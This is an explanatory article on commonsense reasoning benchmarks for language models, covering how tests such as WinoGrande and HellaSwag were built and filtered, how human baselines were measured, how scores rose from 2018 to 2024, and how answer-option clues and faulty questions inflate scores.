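# Language model scores on commonsense reasoning benchmarks, 2018–2024

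## How the questions were made and the human scores measured

A commonsense reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of questions meant to require everyday knowledge of objects, people and events, scored by the share answered correctly. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare language models with one another and with people. Most of the multiple-choice ones date from 2018 and 2019. They grew out of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010. In its best-known item, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," the test-taker must say what is too large. The answer is the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase.

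The two sentences differ in one word, so the difference in the answers must come from that word. Any clue that stays the same across the pair, such as which noun is nearer to the pronoun, suggests the same answer both times and is wrong once. Readers seem to find the answer by knowing that a thing doesn't fit when it is too big or its container is too small. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, recall that in 2011 it still seemed reasonable to think a machine would need similar knowledge. Levesque's rules also excluded pairs that simple word association could solve. For example, they exclude a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together in text.

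The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in an email of February 2011 that the challenge would lead to clever brute-force techniques and no understanding. Schemas were also slow to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the version in common use has only 273 sentences, far too few for fine-tuning, the practice of training a model further on a benchmark's own training questions before testing it. Later benchmark builders wanted tens of thousands of questions. Most of them turned to crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, and so gave up much of the control that an expert has over each item.

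### The tests

ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, is the exception, because examiners had already written its questions for schoolchildren of about 8 to 13. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, collected 7,787 of these science questions and sorted them with two simple programs. One program searched a large web corpus for a sentence that stated the question together with an answer. The other measured how strongly the words of the question were associated with those of each answer, using the formula log [p(x, y) / p(x)p(y)], which compares how often two expressions occur close together with how often they would by chance. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong form the Challenge Set, and the remaining 5,197 form the Easy Set. One Challenge question asks which property of a mineral a person can tell just by looking. The answer is luster,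 but "mineral" often occurs close to "hardness", which is one of the wrong answers.

*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) based its questions on ConceptNet, a large database of linked everyday concepts. A worker saw one concept, such as "river", and three others that stand in the same relation to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". The worker wrote three questions, each of which had only one of those three concepts as its answer, and then added two more wrong options to each question. Most of the difficulty comes from the wrong options. The model that scored 55.9% on the real questions scored 92.3% when the researchers replaced the wrong options with random concepts.

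The remaining tests require choosing a continuation, a referent, an explanation or a method. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) gives a video caption and four phrases, one of which describes what happens next. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) keeps that format but uses longer passages, many of them from the how-to site WikiHow. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) uses Winograd-style pairs written by crowd workers, with a blank in place of the pronoun. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) describes αNLI, short for abductive natural language inference, which gives the beginning and end of a story and two accounts of what came between. In one example, Jenny leaves a window slightly open and comes home to a mess, and the better explanation is a thief. *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) gives practical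 goals with two methods each, such as making an outdoor pillow by blowing into a trash bag or into a tin can.

The table gives the first strong model score for each test. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa is Facebook's 2019 version of it, trained on more data. ESIM+ELMo and DGEM are an earlier kind of neural network. Chance level is the score expected from guessing.

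| Test | Year | Task | Options (chance level) | Questions | First strong model score | Human baseline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 2010 | Find what a pronoun refers to | 2 (50%) | 273 | BERT 72.5% (2019) | 92.1%; 96.5% | Kocijan and colleagues; Sakaguchi and colleagues |
| ARC | 2018 | Answer school science questions | mostly 4 (25%) | 7,787 | Challenge: DGEM 27.1%; Easy: text retrieval 62.6% | none reported | Clark and colleagues |
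| SWAG | 2018 | Continue a video caption | 4 (25%) | 113,000 | ESIM+ELMo 59.2% | 88% | Zellers and colleagues |
| CommonsenseQA | 2018 | Answer everyday questions | 5 (20%) | 12,247 | BERT-Large 55.9% | 88.9% | Talmor and colleagues |
| HellaSwag | 2019 | Continue a caption or how-to text | 4 (25%) | 70,000 | BERT-Large 47.3% | 95.6% | Zellers and colleagues |
| WinoGrande | 2019 | Fill a blank with one of two nouns | 2 (50%) | 12,282 | RoBERTa 79.1% | 94.0% | Sakaguchi and colleagues |
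| αNLI | 2019 | Choose the likelier explanation | 2 (50%) | over 20,000 stories | BERT 68.9% | 91.4% | Bhagavatula and colleagues |
| PIQA | 2019 | Choose the method that works | 2 (50%) | about 21,000 | RoBERTa 77.1% | 94.9% | Bisk and colleagues |

Clark and colleagues give no human score for ARC, so any human line in a chart of ARC results comes from another source. SIQA, a related 2019 test about social situations, has three options per question, so its chance level is 33%.

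### Adversarial filtering

People who write thousands of wrong answers fall into habits. They may use negation or make the false option a little shorter, and a model can learn these habits instead of the task. An unintended pattern that gives away the right answer without the intended reasoning is called a dataset artifact. For SWAG, Zellers and colleagues tried to prevent artifacts by having one model write the wrong answers and other models remove the obvious ones, a procedure they called adversarial filtering.

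1. A small language model, trained on books and then on video captions, writes 1,023 candidate endings for each caption.
2. The program gives each question a working set of nine wrong endings and splits the questions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. A classifier *f* learns on the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. In the test part, the program looks for easy wrong endings, meaning those that the classifier scores below the real one: *f*(real) > *f*(wrong). It replaces two of them per question with candidates that the classifier finds more convincing.
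5. The program draws a new random split and repeats the cycle until the classifier stops getting worse.

Crowd workers then saw the real ending among five remaining endings and picked the best and second best. The real ending served as the right answer if workers picked it first or second, which they did 73.7% of the time.

The procedure removes only the artifacts that its classifier can detect, and the SWAG classifier could detect few. It combined four small models that used features such as sentence length, average word meaning and the order of common words. Their joint accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance, but Zellers and colleagues warned that subtler artifacts probably remained.

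SWAG's endings still contained clues to the right answer. The benchmark appeared in August 2018 with a best model score of 59.2%. BERT soon passed 86%, and by November Talmor and colleagues were describing performance on SWAG as already at human level. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers and colleagues investigated how this had happened. When they trained and tested BERT on the endings alone, without the caption, it still scored 74.8%, against 86.7% with the caption. Scrambling the words of each ending but keeping the caption lowered the score by less than 10 points. With the caption removed and the words scrambled, BERT scored 60.4%, higher than the best earlier model had scored on the intact questions.

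These figures measure how much information the endings carry by themselves. A model that also sees the caption may use the caption more than the 12-point difference suggests. But another experiment supports the same conclusion: a BERT trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, so what it had learned was of little use outside SWAG. The problem came from the small language model that wrote SWAG's endings. When the researchers reran the filtering on that model's endings with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because the pool held too few endings that BERT would mistake for real ones. With endings from GPT, OpenAI's first large language model, accuracy dropped below 30%.

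HellaSwag used the same procedure, with GPT writing the wrong endings and BERT-Large filtering them. Filtering reduced BERT's accuracy on WikiHow to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three, because a longer text gives GPT more chances to make a detectable mistake. People also have more chances to notice a mistake in a longer text, and the researchers chose two sentences as a compromise. BERT-Large scored 47.3% on the finished benchmark.

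Bhagavatula and colleagues found that filtering questions with one model lowered that model's score most, but also made the questions harder for another model. Their evidence is the most useful here because they ran the filter with both GPT and BERT. For each story, they kept a right and a wrong human-written explanation that the filter model found hard to tell apart. Before filtering, BERT scored 88% and GPT 80%. With GPT as the filter, GPT fell below 53% and BERT fell to 72%; with BERT as the filter, BERT fell to 68.9% and GPT to 63.1%. PIQA shows a slight sign of the same effect. Bisk and colleagues filtered it with BERT, which then scored 66.8%, behind the older GPT at 69.2%, though BERT beat GPT on most other tests of the time. The first scores in the table therefore somewhat overstate how far language models in general were from people.

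WinoGrande introduced AfLite, a method that needs less computation and that PIQA also used. The original procedure retrains a model in every round and needs a large stock of spare wrong answers. AfLite needs neither, because it deletes whole questions. For WinoGrande, crowd workers wrote 77,000 questions, and about 53,000 survived a check by three other workers. Sakaguchi and colleagues used 6,000 of these to fine-tune RoBERTa, then discarded them. The tuned RoBERTa converted each of the other 47,000 once into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.

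Each round of AfLite then trains 64 linear classifiers, every one on a different random 10,000 embeddings, and lets them predict the answers to the questions they have not seen. A question's score is

score = correct predictions / all predictions made for that question.

AfLite scores each question by the share of linear classifiers that pick the right answer from its embedding. Because linear classifiers are very simple, a question that most of them get right can probably be answered from surface patterns. Each round removes the highest-scoring questions, up to 500, from among those at 0.75 or higher. The process stops when fewer than 500 qualify or when no more than 10,000 questions remain. For WinoGrande, this left 12,282 questions.

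In one pair that AfLite deleted, a monkey loved the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them exciting, or dull. The pair can be answered by matching "exciting" with "loved" and "dull" with "ignored", without knowing anything about monkeys or toys. Sakaguchi and colleagues also used KL divergence to measure how far apart the embeddings of the two answer classes were. AfLite reduced it from 2.53 to 0.12, while deleting the same number of questions at random left it at 2.51.

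AfLite sometimes removed one question of a pair and kept the other, so about a third of the surviving questions have no twin. For those, Levesque's argument that only the changed word can decide the answer no longer holds. RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on about 41,000 questions, most of which AfLite had rejected. When trained on the 9,248 filtered questions alone, it stayed at chance level.

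### Human baselines

A human baseline is the score on a benchmark of a particular group of people tested in a particular way. For the tests from SWAG onwards, the people were crowd workers, and the published figure is the score of their majority vote.

Human scores were measured in different ways. For CommonsenseQA, Talmor and colleagues had five workers answer each of 100 random questions. The workers had not helped write the questions and took no qualifying test. For WinoGrande, three workers voted on each question. For PIQA, Bisk and colleagues used only workers who had scored at least 90% on a qualifying task. These workers answered the development questions, whereas the models' headline scores come from the test questions. The αNLI paper gives three voters per question in its main text but seven in its appendix. HellaSwag's human score comes from five voters and 200 questions from each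 of its two sources. It was 94.0% on video captions and 96.5% on WikiHow, or 95.6% overall when weighted by each source's share of the test set.

A majority vote usually beats a typical voter because people's slips are scattered, and one person's slip is outvoted by the others. SWAG is the one test here for which the researchers published both figures. On 100 questions a single worker scored 82.8%, a panel of three 85% and a panel of five 88%. If each worker were right with probability 0.828, independently of the rest, then at least three of five would be right with probability

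10(0.828)³(0.172)² + 5(0.828)⁴(0.172) + (0.828)⁵ ≈ 0.96.

The actual panel scored well below 96%, probably because workers err on the same questions, where the wording is unclear or the official answer is doubtful, and extra votes do little to correct those errors. Pooling still added five points. BERT's 86% on SWAG was higher than the scores of the single worker and the paper's first author, who took the test as an expert and got 85%, but lower than that of the panel of five. Whether BERT had reached human level in late 2018 therefore depended on which human score was used for comparison. A sample of 100 questions also has a margin of error of about six points either way, wide enough to cover all four scores.

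The way questions are selected also raises the human score. Before human checking, people agreed with the official answer on only 60% of HellaSwag's video captions. Zellers and colleagues replaced wrong endings that workers found realistic and kept the 25,000 captions with the best agreement, which raised human accuracy to 94%. This selection is reasonable because a question without a clear answer tests nothing, but it means that HellaSwag's human score of 95.6% comes from questions chosen partly because people get them right. WinoGrande used a milder form of selection, in which a question entered the pool only if at least two of its three checkers answered it correctly.

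The best-known critique of human baselines covers other benchmarks and mostly finds errors in the opposite direction. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SQuAD, a reading test, and SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks that includes a version of the Winograd schemas. The best systems beat the human baseline on six of the ten. But people had answered only a sample of the test questions, in one case 3%, while the systems had answered all of them. Where researchers disclosed pay, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and poorly paid workers may not have tried very hard. The answer keys also contained mistakes, which a model can learn to reproduce from the training questions but a person cannot. Declerck and colleagues concluded that claims of superhuman performance had no real support, but that without fair experiments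 nobody could claim the opposite either.

Small samples and uneven procedures are just as common in the commonsense tests. Low pay and errors in the answer key lower human scores, while voting and selecting questions that people agree on raise them, and nobody has measured the net effect for any of the eight tests. Two studies of the Winograd schemas give some idea of how much human scores vary. One found 92.1% in 2015, and Sakaguchi and colleagues, with their own workers, found 96.5%.

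The human baselines are still usable as a rough reference despite a spread of four or five points. In the papers that introduced the benchmarks, BERT trailed people by 48 points on HellaSwag, 33 on CommonsenseQA and 22 on αNLI, and no change in the voting rule would close these gaps. The baselines also show that people can agree on an answer to most questions, and that a perfect score may be impossible. But they are too imprecise to establish the month in which a model overtook people if its lead was only two or three points.

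## How the scores rose from 2018 to 2024

Language models closed most of the gap to the human baselines within about three years, but no single organisation recorded the whole rise. Stanford University's yearly survey of artificial intelligence, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report*, charted scores on only two of the tests, ARC in the 2019 edition and αNLI in the 2022 and 2023 editions. The 2024 edition still includes αNLI in a chart comparing models with people, but lists it among the benchmarks the survey no longer follows. In the 2025 edition, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC Challenge appear only in a chart rating how well benchmarks are designed. The human comparison that the AI Index published in 2026 covers eleven tests, none of them from this family of benchmarks.

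The other scores come from public leaderboards and from papers by the teams that built the models. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021) and *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) are the most important papers for the years up to 2021. After 2021, the main figures come from the technical reports that OpenAI and Google published with their models.

The table lists the landmark results. In a few-shot evaluation, the model sees only a few solved examples in its prompt and, unlike a fine-tuned model, has not been trained on the benchmark's own questions. The number in brackets is the number of examples.

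| Test | Date | Model | Evaluation | Score | Human baseline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 2016 | Best contest entry | Contest, on related pronoun problems | 58% | – | Kocijan and colleagues |
| Winograd schemas | May 2019 | BERT | Fine-tuned on other pronoun problems | 72.5% | 92.1%; 96.5% | Kocijan and colleagues |
| Winograd schemas | Nov 2019 | RoBERTa | Fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 90.1% | 92.1%; 96.5% | Sakaguchi and colleagues |
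| ARC Easy | Sept 2019 | FreeLB-RoBERTa | Fine-tuned | 85.4% | none | AI Index |
| ARC Challenge | Sept 2019 | FreeLB-RoBERTa | Fine-tuned | 67.7% | none | AI Index |
| ARC Challenge | Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | Few-shot (25) | 96.3% | none | OpenAI |
| HellaSwag | May 2020 | GPT-3 | Few-shot (20) | 79.3% | 95.6% | OpenAI |
| HellaSwag | Mar 2021 | UNICORN | Fine-tuned | 93.9% | 95.6% | Lourie and colleagues |
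| HellaSwag | Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | Few-shot (10) | 95.3% | 95.6% | OpenAI |
| WinoGrande | May 2020 | GPT-3 | Few-shot (50) | 77.7% | 94.0% | OpenAI |
| WinoGrande | 2021 | UNICORN | Fine-tuned | 91.2% | 94.0% | WinoGrande leaderboard |
| WinoGrande | Apr 2022 | PaLM | Few-shot (5) | 85.1% | 94.0% | Google |
| WinoGrande | Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | Few-shot (5) | 87.5% | 94.0% | OpenAI |
| CommonsenseQA | Mar 2021 | UNICORN | Fine-tuned | 79.3% | 88.9% | Lourie and colleagues |
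| CommonsenseQA | Dec 2021 | KEAR | Fine-tuned, with looked-up text | 89.4% | 88.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| CommonsenseQA | 2023 | GPT-4 | Prompted, no fine-tuning | 82.0% | 88.9% | AI Index |
| PIQA | May 2020 | GPT-3 | Few-shot (50) | 82.8% | 94.9% | OpenAI |
| PIQA | Mar 2021 | UNICORN | Fine-tuned | 90.1% | 94.9% | Lourie and colleagues |
| SIQA | Mar 2021 | UNICORN | Fine-tuned | 83.2% | 84.4% | Lourie and colleagues |
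| αNLI | Mar 2021 | UNICORN | Fine-tuned | 87.3% | 91.4%; 92.9% | Lourie and colleagues |
| αNLI | 2021 | Top leaderboard entry | Leaderboard, training set available | 91.87% | 91.4%; 92.9% | AI Index |
| αNLI | 2022 | Top leaderboard entry | Leaderboard, training set available | 93.65% | 91.4%; 92.9% | AI Index |

### Fine-tuned models

Scores on the Winograd schemas rose suddenly. The best program in the 2016 contest got 58% on similar pronoun problems. BERT reached 72.5% on the schemas themselves in May 2019, and RoBERTa reached 90.1% six months later. RoBERTa was a stronger model than BERT, and WinoGrande had since supplied about 40,000 training sentences in the same style.

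Scores on ARC also rose quickly. The best model in the 2018 paper that introduced the Challenge Set scored 27.1% on it. By September 2019, after 26 submissions to the leaderboard, the top score was 67.7%. The leading model was a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned with small, deliberate changes to its input. It scored almost 18 points higher on the Easy Set, so the Challenge Set questions, which two simple programs had picked out in 2018, were still harder for a much better model.

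Lourie and colleagues built UNICORN from T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. They trained it on six commonsense datasets together and then on each benchmark separately. UNICORN set records on eight benchmarks. It scored 93.9% on HellaSwag, less than two years after BERT-Large had scored 47.3%.

Model size probably contributed more to these scores than shared training did. When Lourie and colleagues also tried shared training on T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters, it raised αNLI from 77.8% to 79.5%, PIQA from 80.2% to 82.2%, and HellaSwag only from 82.8% to 83.0%. UNICORN, which was trained similarly but is 14 times as large, scored 8 to 11 points higher on all three. The comparison is rough because the T5-Large scores come from development questions. Shared training did reduce the amount of data needed. With it, T5-Large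 needed about 5,000 CommonsenseQA questions to match the score it otherwise reached with about 10,000.

UNICORN has two published scores on WinoGrande. The 86.6% that Lourie and colleagues report is the leaderboard's learning-curve score, which combines a model's scores after training on sets of different sizes, from 160 questions to about 40,000. The 91.2% in the table is UNICORN's accuracy after training on the largest set, and is the figure to compare with other models' accuracy.

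The claim that a model had passed people on CommonsenseQA rests on KEAR, a Microsoft system from December 2021. KEAR looks up text about each question and answer option and adds it to what the model reads. The text comes from three places:

1. ConceptNet, the database of linked concepts. If it has a direct link between the question's concept and the option, KEAR adds that link. Otherwise it adds the highest-scoring link that starts from the option.
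2. Wiktionary, which supplies a definition of each of the two concepts.
3. Training questions, from CommonsenseQA alone or from a pool of up to 17 datasets. KEAR finds the ten most similar ones and adds them with their correct answers.

Xu and colleagues measured how much each source added. One of their base models, DeBERTaV3-large, scored 84.6% on the development questions without any of the sources. Links alone raised this to 86.7%, definitions alone to 85.1% and training questions alone to 87.1%. Using all three raised it to 91.2%, a gain larger than the sum of the separate gains. The final system combined several models and scored 89.4% on the test questions, compared with a human baseline of 88.9%.

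KEAR's half-point lead is too small to show that it was better than people, because the human baseline has a six-point margin of error. KEAR could also consult ConceptNet, the source of the questions, so its score reflects access to a reference work unusually close to the test. Still, models had closed a 33-point gap in three years, which the margin of error cannot explain.

Larger models did not always score higher. In the same experiments, ELECTRA-base, with 110 million parameters, got 75.0% on the development questions, while a fine-tuned GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got 73.0%.

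### Few-shot models

Fine-tuning requires thousands of training questions and produces a separate version of the model for each test. OpenAI's May 2020 report on GPT-3 popularized a method that needs neither. The evaluator puts a few solved questions in the prompt, adds the new question, and checks which answer the model gives the highest probability. An evaluation with no solved questions in the prompt is called zero-shot.

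There are two ways to find out which answer the model prefers. The first uses likelihood. A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, given the text before it. For a question *q* and an option *a* made of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the evaluation program adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

log P(*a* | *q*) = log P(*t*₁ | *q*) + log P(*t*₂ | *q*, *t*₁) + … + log P(*t*ₙ | *q*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)

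The model's answer is the option with the highest total probability. Each extra token lowers the total, so long options are at a disadvantage. Suppose one option has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and another has four tokens with probability 0.5 each. The first option has the higher total probability, 0.10 against 0.06. But the second has the higher geometric mean per token, 0.50 against 0.32, so the same model gives a different answer when options are scored by the average instead of the total.

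OpenAI used the per-token average for most tests. For ARC, it divided an option's probability after the question by its probability after "Answer:" alone, which corrects for phrases that are common regardless of the question. On WinoGrande, the program puts each noun in the blank and compares the probability of the rest of the sentence. For the trophy sentence from the Winograd schemas, it would compare the probability of "is too large" after "the trophy" and after "the suitcase".

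The second way is generation. The prompt lists the options with letters, the model writes a letter, and a program checks it against the answer key. This also works for models whose developers do not release the probabilities. It changes the task, because the model can compare the options. The likelihood method usually scores each option without showing the model the others.

GPT-3's first results, with examples in the prompt, were 79.3% on HellaSwag and 77.7% on WinoGrande, but only 51.5% on ARC Challenge, well below the previous year's record for fine-tuned models. Without the examples, its WinoGrande score fell 7.5 points to 70.2%, while its HellaSwag score barely changed, at 78.9%.

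Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, reached 83.8% on HellaSwag and 85.1% on WinoGrande in April 2022. In February 2023 Meta's LLaMA showed that a smaller model could do about as well on some of the tests. Its largest version, with 65 billion parameters, scored 84.2% on HellaSwag, compared with 83.4% for PaLM, both zero-shot. On WinoGrande, also zero-shot, it scored 77.0%, four points below PaLM and seven above GPT-3.

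In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, 96.3% on ARC Challenge and 87.5% on WinoGrande. It scored more than 11 points higher than PaLM on HellaSwag but only 2.4 points higher on WinoGrande. A year later, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 0.1 points higher than GPT-4 on HellaSwag and ARC Challenge, and one point higher on WinoGrande.

A chart that joins fine-tuned and few-shot scores into one line is misleading. On WinoGrande, the line would rise to 91.2% in 2021 (UNICORN), fall to 85.1% in 2022 (PaLM) and rise again to 87.5% in 2023 (GPT-4). The drop occurs because UNICORN was fine-tuned on about 40,000 WinoGrande questions, which had the same format as the test questions and came from the same kind of crowd workers, while PaLM and GPT-4 were given only five examples. A line showing only the best score to date would stay flat after 2021 and would not show the ten points that few-shot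 models gained between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Some later scores are also lower than earlier ones on other benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, KEAR scored 89.4% and GPT-4 later scored 82.0%. The GPT-4 figure, which the AI Index reprinted in 2024, comes from a study of whether models can correct themselves. GPT-4's score fell to 79.5% after it reviewed its answers once and was 80.0% after a second review, so the change in prompting procedure alone lowered the score by at least two points. The widest gap is on SIQA, where UNICORN scored 83.2% in 2021 and the largest LLaMA model scored 52.3% zero-shot in 2023.

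Fine-tuned and few-shot scores suit different purposes. Fine-tuned scores show how well a model can do on a test after training on similar questions. Few-shot testing is closer to the situation of the crowd workers behind the human baselines, who had not studied thousands of such questions with the answers. For most large models since 2022, only few-shot scores are available.

### Comparing scores across tests

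Raw scores also mislead when the tests have different chance levels, as HellaSwag (25%) and WinoGrande (50%) do. One correction is to measure how far a score has moved from chance towards the human baseline:

share of the way = (score − chance) / (human baseline − chance)

For the first strong scores on the two tests, this gives

HellaSwag: (47.3 − 25) / (95.6 − 25) = 22.3 / 70.6 ≈ 32%

WinoGrande: (79.1 − 50) / (94.0 − 50) = 29.1 / 44.0 ≈ 66%

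RoBERTa's 79.1% on WinoGrande was two thirds of the way from random guessing to human performance, even though it was more than four fifths of the human score. Correcting for guessing can also separate similar scores. GPT-3 scored 79.3% on HellaSwag, which is 77% of the way to human performance, and 77.7% on WinoGrande, which is 63% of the way. GPT-4 got over 99% of the way on HellaSwag and 85% on WinoGrande.

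In its charts comparing models with people, the AI Index divides each year's best score by the human baseline without first subtracting chance. A program that guessed at random on αNLI would therefore appear at 54% of human level. The best αNLI score of 2019, about 84.2%, is 91% of human level on that scale, but 80% of the way from chance to the human baseline.

The year in which models passed people on αNLI depends on which of two human baselines is used. Bhagavatula and colleagues reported 91.4% in the original paper, while the AI Index used 92.9%. The best model score was 91.87% in 2021 and 93.65% in 2022. Models were therefore already above the lower baseline in 2021, by 0.47 points, and passed the higher one in 2022, as the AI Index reported in its 2023 edition.

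The two human baselines for αNLI, 91.4% and 92.9%, differ by 1.5 points, which shifts the date when models reached human level by a year. In 2022 the AI Index wrote that the top systems were close to human level but could not reach it, and that abductive reasoning therefore remained a challenge for AI. But the top score, 91.87%, was above the original baseline of 91.4%. The 2024 edition of the AI Index moved the date to 2021 without explaining why. That date fits the 91.4% baseline but not the 92.9% printed in earlier editions. It is safest to say that the best models reached the human range on αNLI in 2021 or 2022.

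### The Open LLM Leaderboard

From 2023 the most visible place for these tests was the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. Developers of such models had often reported scores using their own test settings. Hugging Face ran every submitted model through the same program with the same prompts, which made the scores comparable. The leaderboard began in May 2023 with four tests, including the commonsense benchmarks ARC Challenge (with 25 examples in the prompt) and HellaSwag (with 10). It added WinoGrande (with 5) in November. OpenAI had used the same numbers of examples for GPT-4. The other tests that stayed on the leaderboard covered exam questions, common misconceptions and arithmetic word problems.

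In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six tests with harder ones. It said that some of the old tests contained errors, that some newer models showed signs of contamination, meaning that their training data included benchmark questions, and that the tests had become too easy for models. As an example of tests that had become too easy, it said that models were reaching human level on HellaSwag and ARC. The published human baseline for HellaSwag supports this, but ARC has no published human baseline.

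In 2025 and 2026, mainly developers of small open models still report scores on the older commonsense tests, probably because the tests still separate weaker models from stronger ones at these sizes. In Google's Gemma 3 family, released in March 2025, the model with 1 billion parameters scored 62.3% on HellaSwag and the one with 27 billion scored 85.6%. On WinoGrande, where guessing would score 50%, the same two models scored 58.2% and 78.8%.

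## What can raise a score besides commonsense reasoning

A benchmark score measures how often a model picks the official answer, regardless of how it got there. The answer options may reveal the answer, the question may be faulty, or the question may have appeared in the model's training data. The more these factors contribute to scores, the lower the benchmark's construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

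### Clues in the answer options

The task in HellaSwag is to choose the ending that follows from a passage, so without the passage a model should do no better than guess. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on the 10,042 validation questions, eight with between 1 and 2 billion parameters and two with 32 billion. When they removed the passage, the models chose the same ending as on the intact question 68% of the time on average. When they replaced it with "Lorem ipsum" filler text, the average was about 65%.

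The 68% includes wrong answers that stayed wrong, so accuracy is easier to interpret. Qwen 2.5, one of the two large models, scored 84% with the passage and 62% without it when the researchers compared the probabilities of the endings. Guessing would give 25%, so the share of its lead over guessing that survived was

(62 − 25) / (84 − 25) = 37 / 59 ≈ 63%

When Qwen was given all four endings together and had to name one, it scored 92% with the passage and 70% without it. None of the ten models scored above 70% without the passage, so clues in the endings alone probably cannot explain scores of 85% or 95%. But filtering HellaSwag's endings with BERT in 2019 left many clues that later models can use.

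Length can raise a model's score on HellaSwag, because the correct endings are often longer than the machine-written wrong ones. Chizhov and colleagues scored each ending by its average log probability per token, as OpenAI had done for GPT-3. This method tends to favor longer endings, because the first words of any text are hard to predict and later words are easier. In half of the questions, the shortest ending is more than 17% shorter than the longest. Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, scored 72% when the correct ending was the longest and 59% when it was not. Scoring by total log probability instead favors shorter endings.

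Chizhov and colleagues ran similar checks on PIQA and WinoGrande with Gemma 3 12B, a Google model.

| Test | Chance level | Intact question | Question removed | Filler text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 79.2% | 64.6% | 52.3% |
| PIQA | 50% | 86.4% | 77.1% | 71.4% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 58.9% | 49.8% | 49.0% |

Gemma kept about three quarters of its lead over random guessing on PIQA when it wasn't shown the goal. Some of that lead could still come from knowledge of physical objects, which PIQA is supposed to test. A person who rejects blowing into a tin can as a method, without knowing what the method is for, is using some of that knowledge. By contrast, anyone can reject a HellaSwag ending that recommends a choice of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" car seats because of the repetition alone.

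WinoGrande passed the check because its options are short nouns, which give no clue to the answer without the sentence. Gemma's score also had little room to fall, since it was only nine points above chance on the intact questions.

### Clues in the Winograd schemas

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Back to Square One* (2021) that much of the apparent progress on Winograd schemas came from lenient scoring, leftover clues in the sentences, and knowledge that models picked up from fine-tuning data.

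The scoring is lenient because a model that picks the same noun in both sentences of a pair, despite the changed word, still earns one point out of two. Elazar and colleagues gave a point only when a model got both sentences right, which lowers the chance level from 50% to 25%. Under this rule, the score of a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on WinoGrande fell from 89.7% to 79.4% on the original schemas, still more than three times the chance level. The model's 28 mistakes were all in different pairs, so in about a fifth of the pairs, changing the decisive word did not change its answer.

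On WinoGrande, the same model fell from 71.5% to 58.5%. Elazar and colleagues had to leave out the questions without a twin, which turned out to be easier. RoBERTa scored 78.3% on the whole development set, which implies about 84% on the questions without a twin. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the questions in the filtered dataset have no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%.

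To look for artifacts, Elazar and colleagues removed so much from the sentences that a person could not answer them. One version left out both nouns. The other kept only the part with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large", and RoBERTa still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. On the original Winograd schemas, RoBERTa got 40.4% of pairs right without the nouns and 33.9% with only the pronoun part, where chance is 25%. On WinoGrande it got 31.1% and 22.3%. Ernest Davis and his colleagues wrote the original schemas carefully, but those schemas contain more clues than WinoGrande's filtered crowd-written sentences. Memory may also have helped, since RoBERTa solved the famous trophy pair in both versions.

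In an earlier study, people marked 37 of the 273 schemas as solvable by word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" must be repaired, and "repaired" is associated more with roofs than with trees. But RoBERTa scored 89.7% with the marked schemas included and 89.5% without them, so these obvious cases explain almost none of its success.

Elazar and colleagues also suspected that models learned facts, as well as the format of the test, during fine-tuning. One schema depends on the fact that steel is strong, and a WinoGrande training sentence describes a steel property as harder than a wooden one. To test what models had learned before fine-tuning, the researchers replaced the pronoun with the right noun and left the changed word blank, as in "because the trophy is too ___". BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a more compact variant of BERT, then filled the blank with either "large"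 or "small".

On WinoGrande, no model got more than 20.8% of pairs right, which is below chance, and Elazar and colleagues concluded that popular models perform randomly. Results on the original schemas do not support so strong a conclusion, because the largest ALBERT got 57.6% of those pairs right, and 54.8% without the schemas that people had marked. Elazar and colleagues gave more weight to WinoGrande because it has fewer artifacts, but they also noted that its sentences are often unnatural, which could cause errors in a model that has not trained on them. ALBERT improved suddenly after only 500 training sentences, which are too few to teach it many facts. This suggests that the model already had some of the knowledge and needed training to use it.

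### Faulty questions

Some faults in benchmark questions make them easier to answer. Chizhov and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to check every HellaSwag validation question for faults. It found at least one implausible wrong answer in 85.1% of questions and at least one wrong answer with a language error in 68.6%. Both faults can raise scores. For example, a model can eliminate a garbled ending without understanding the passage.

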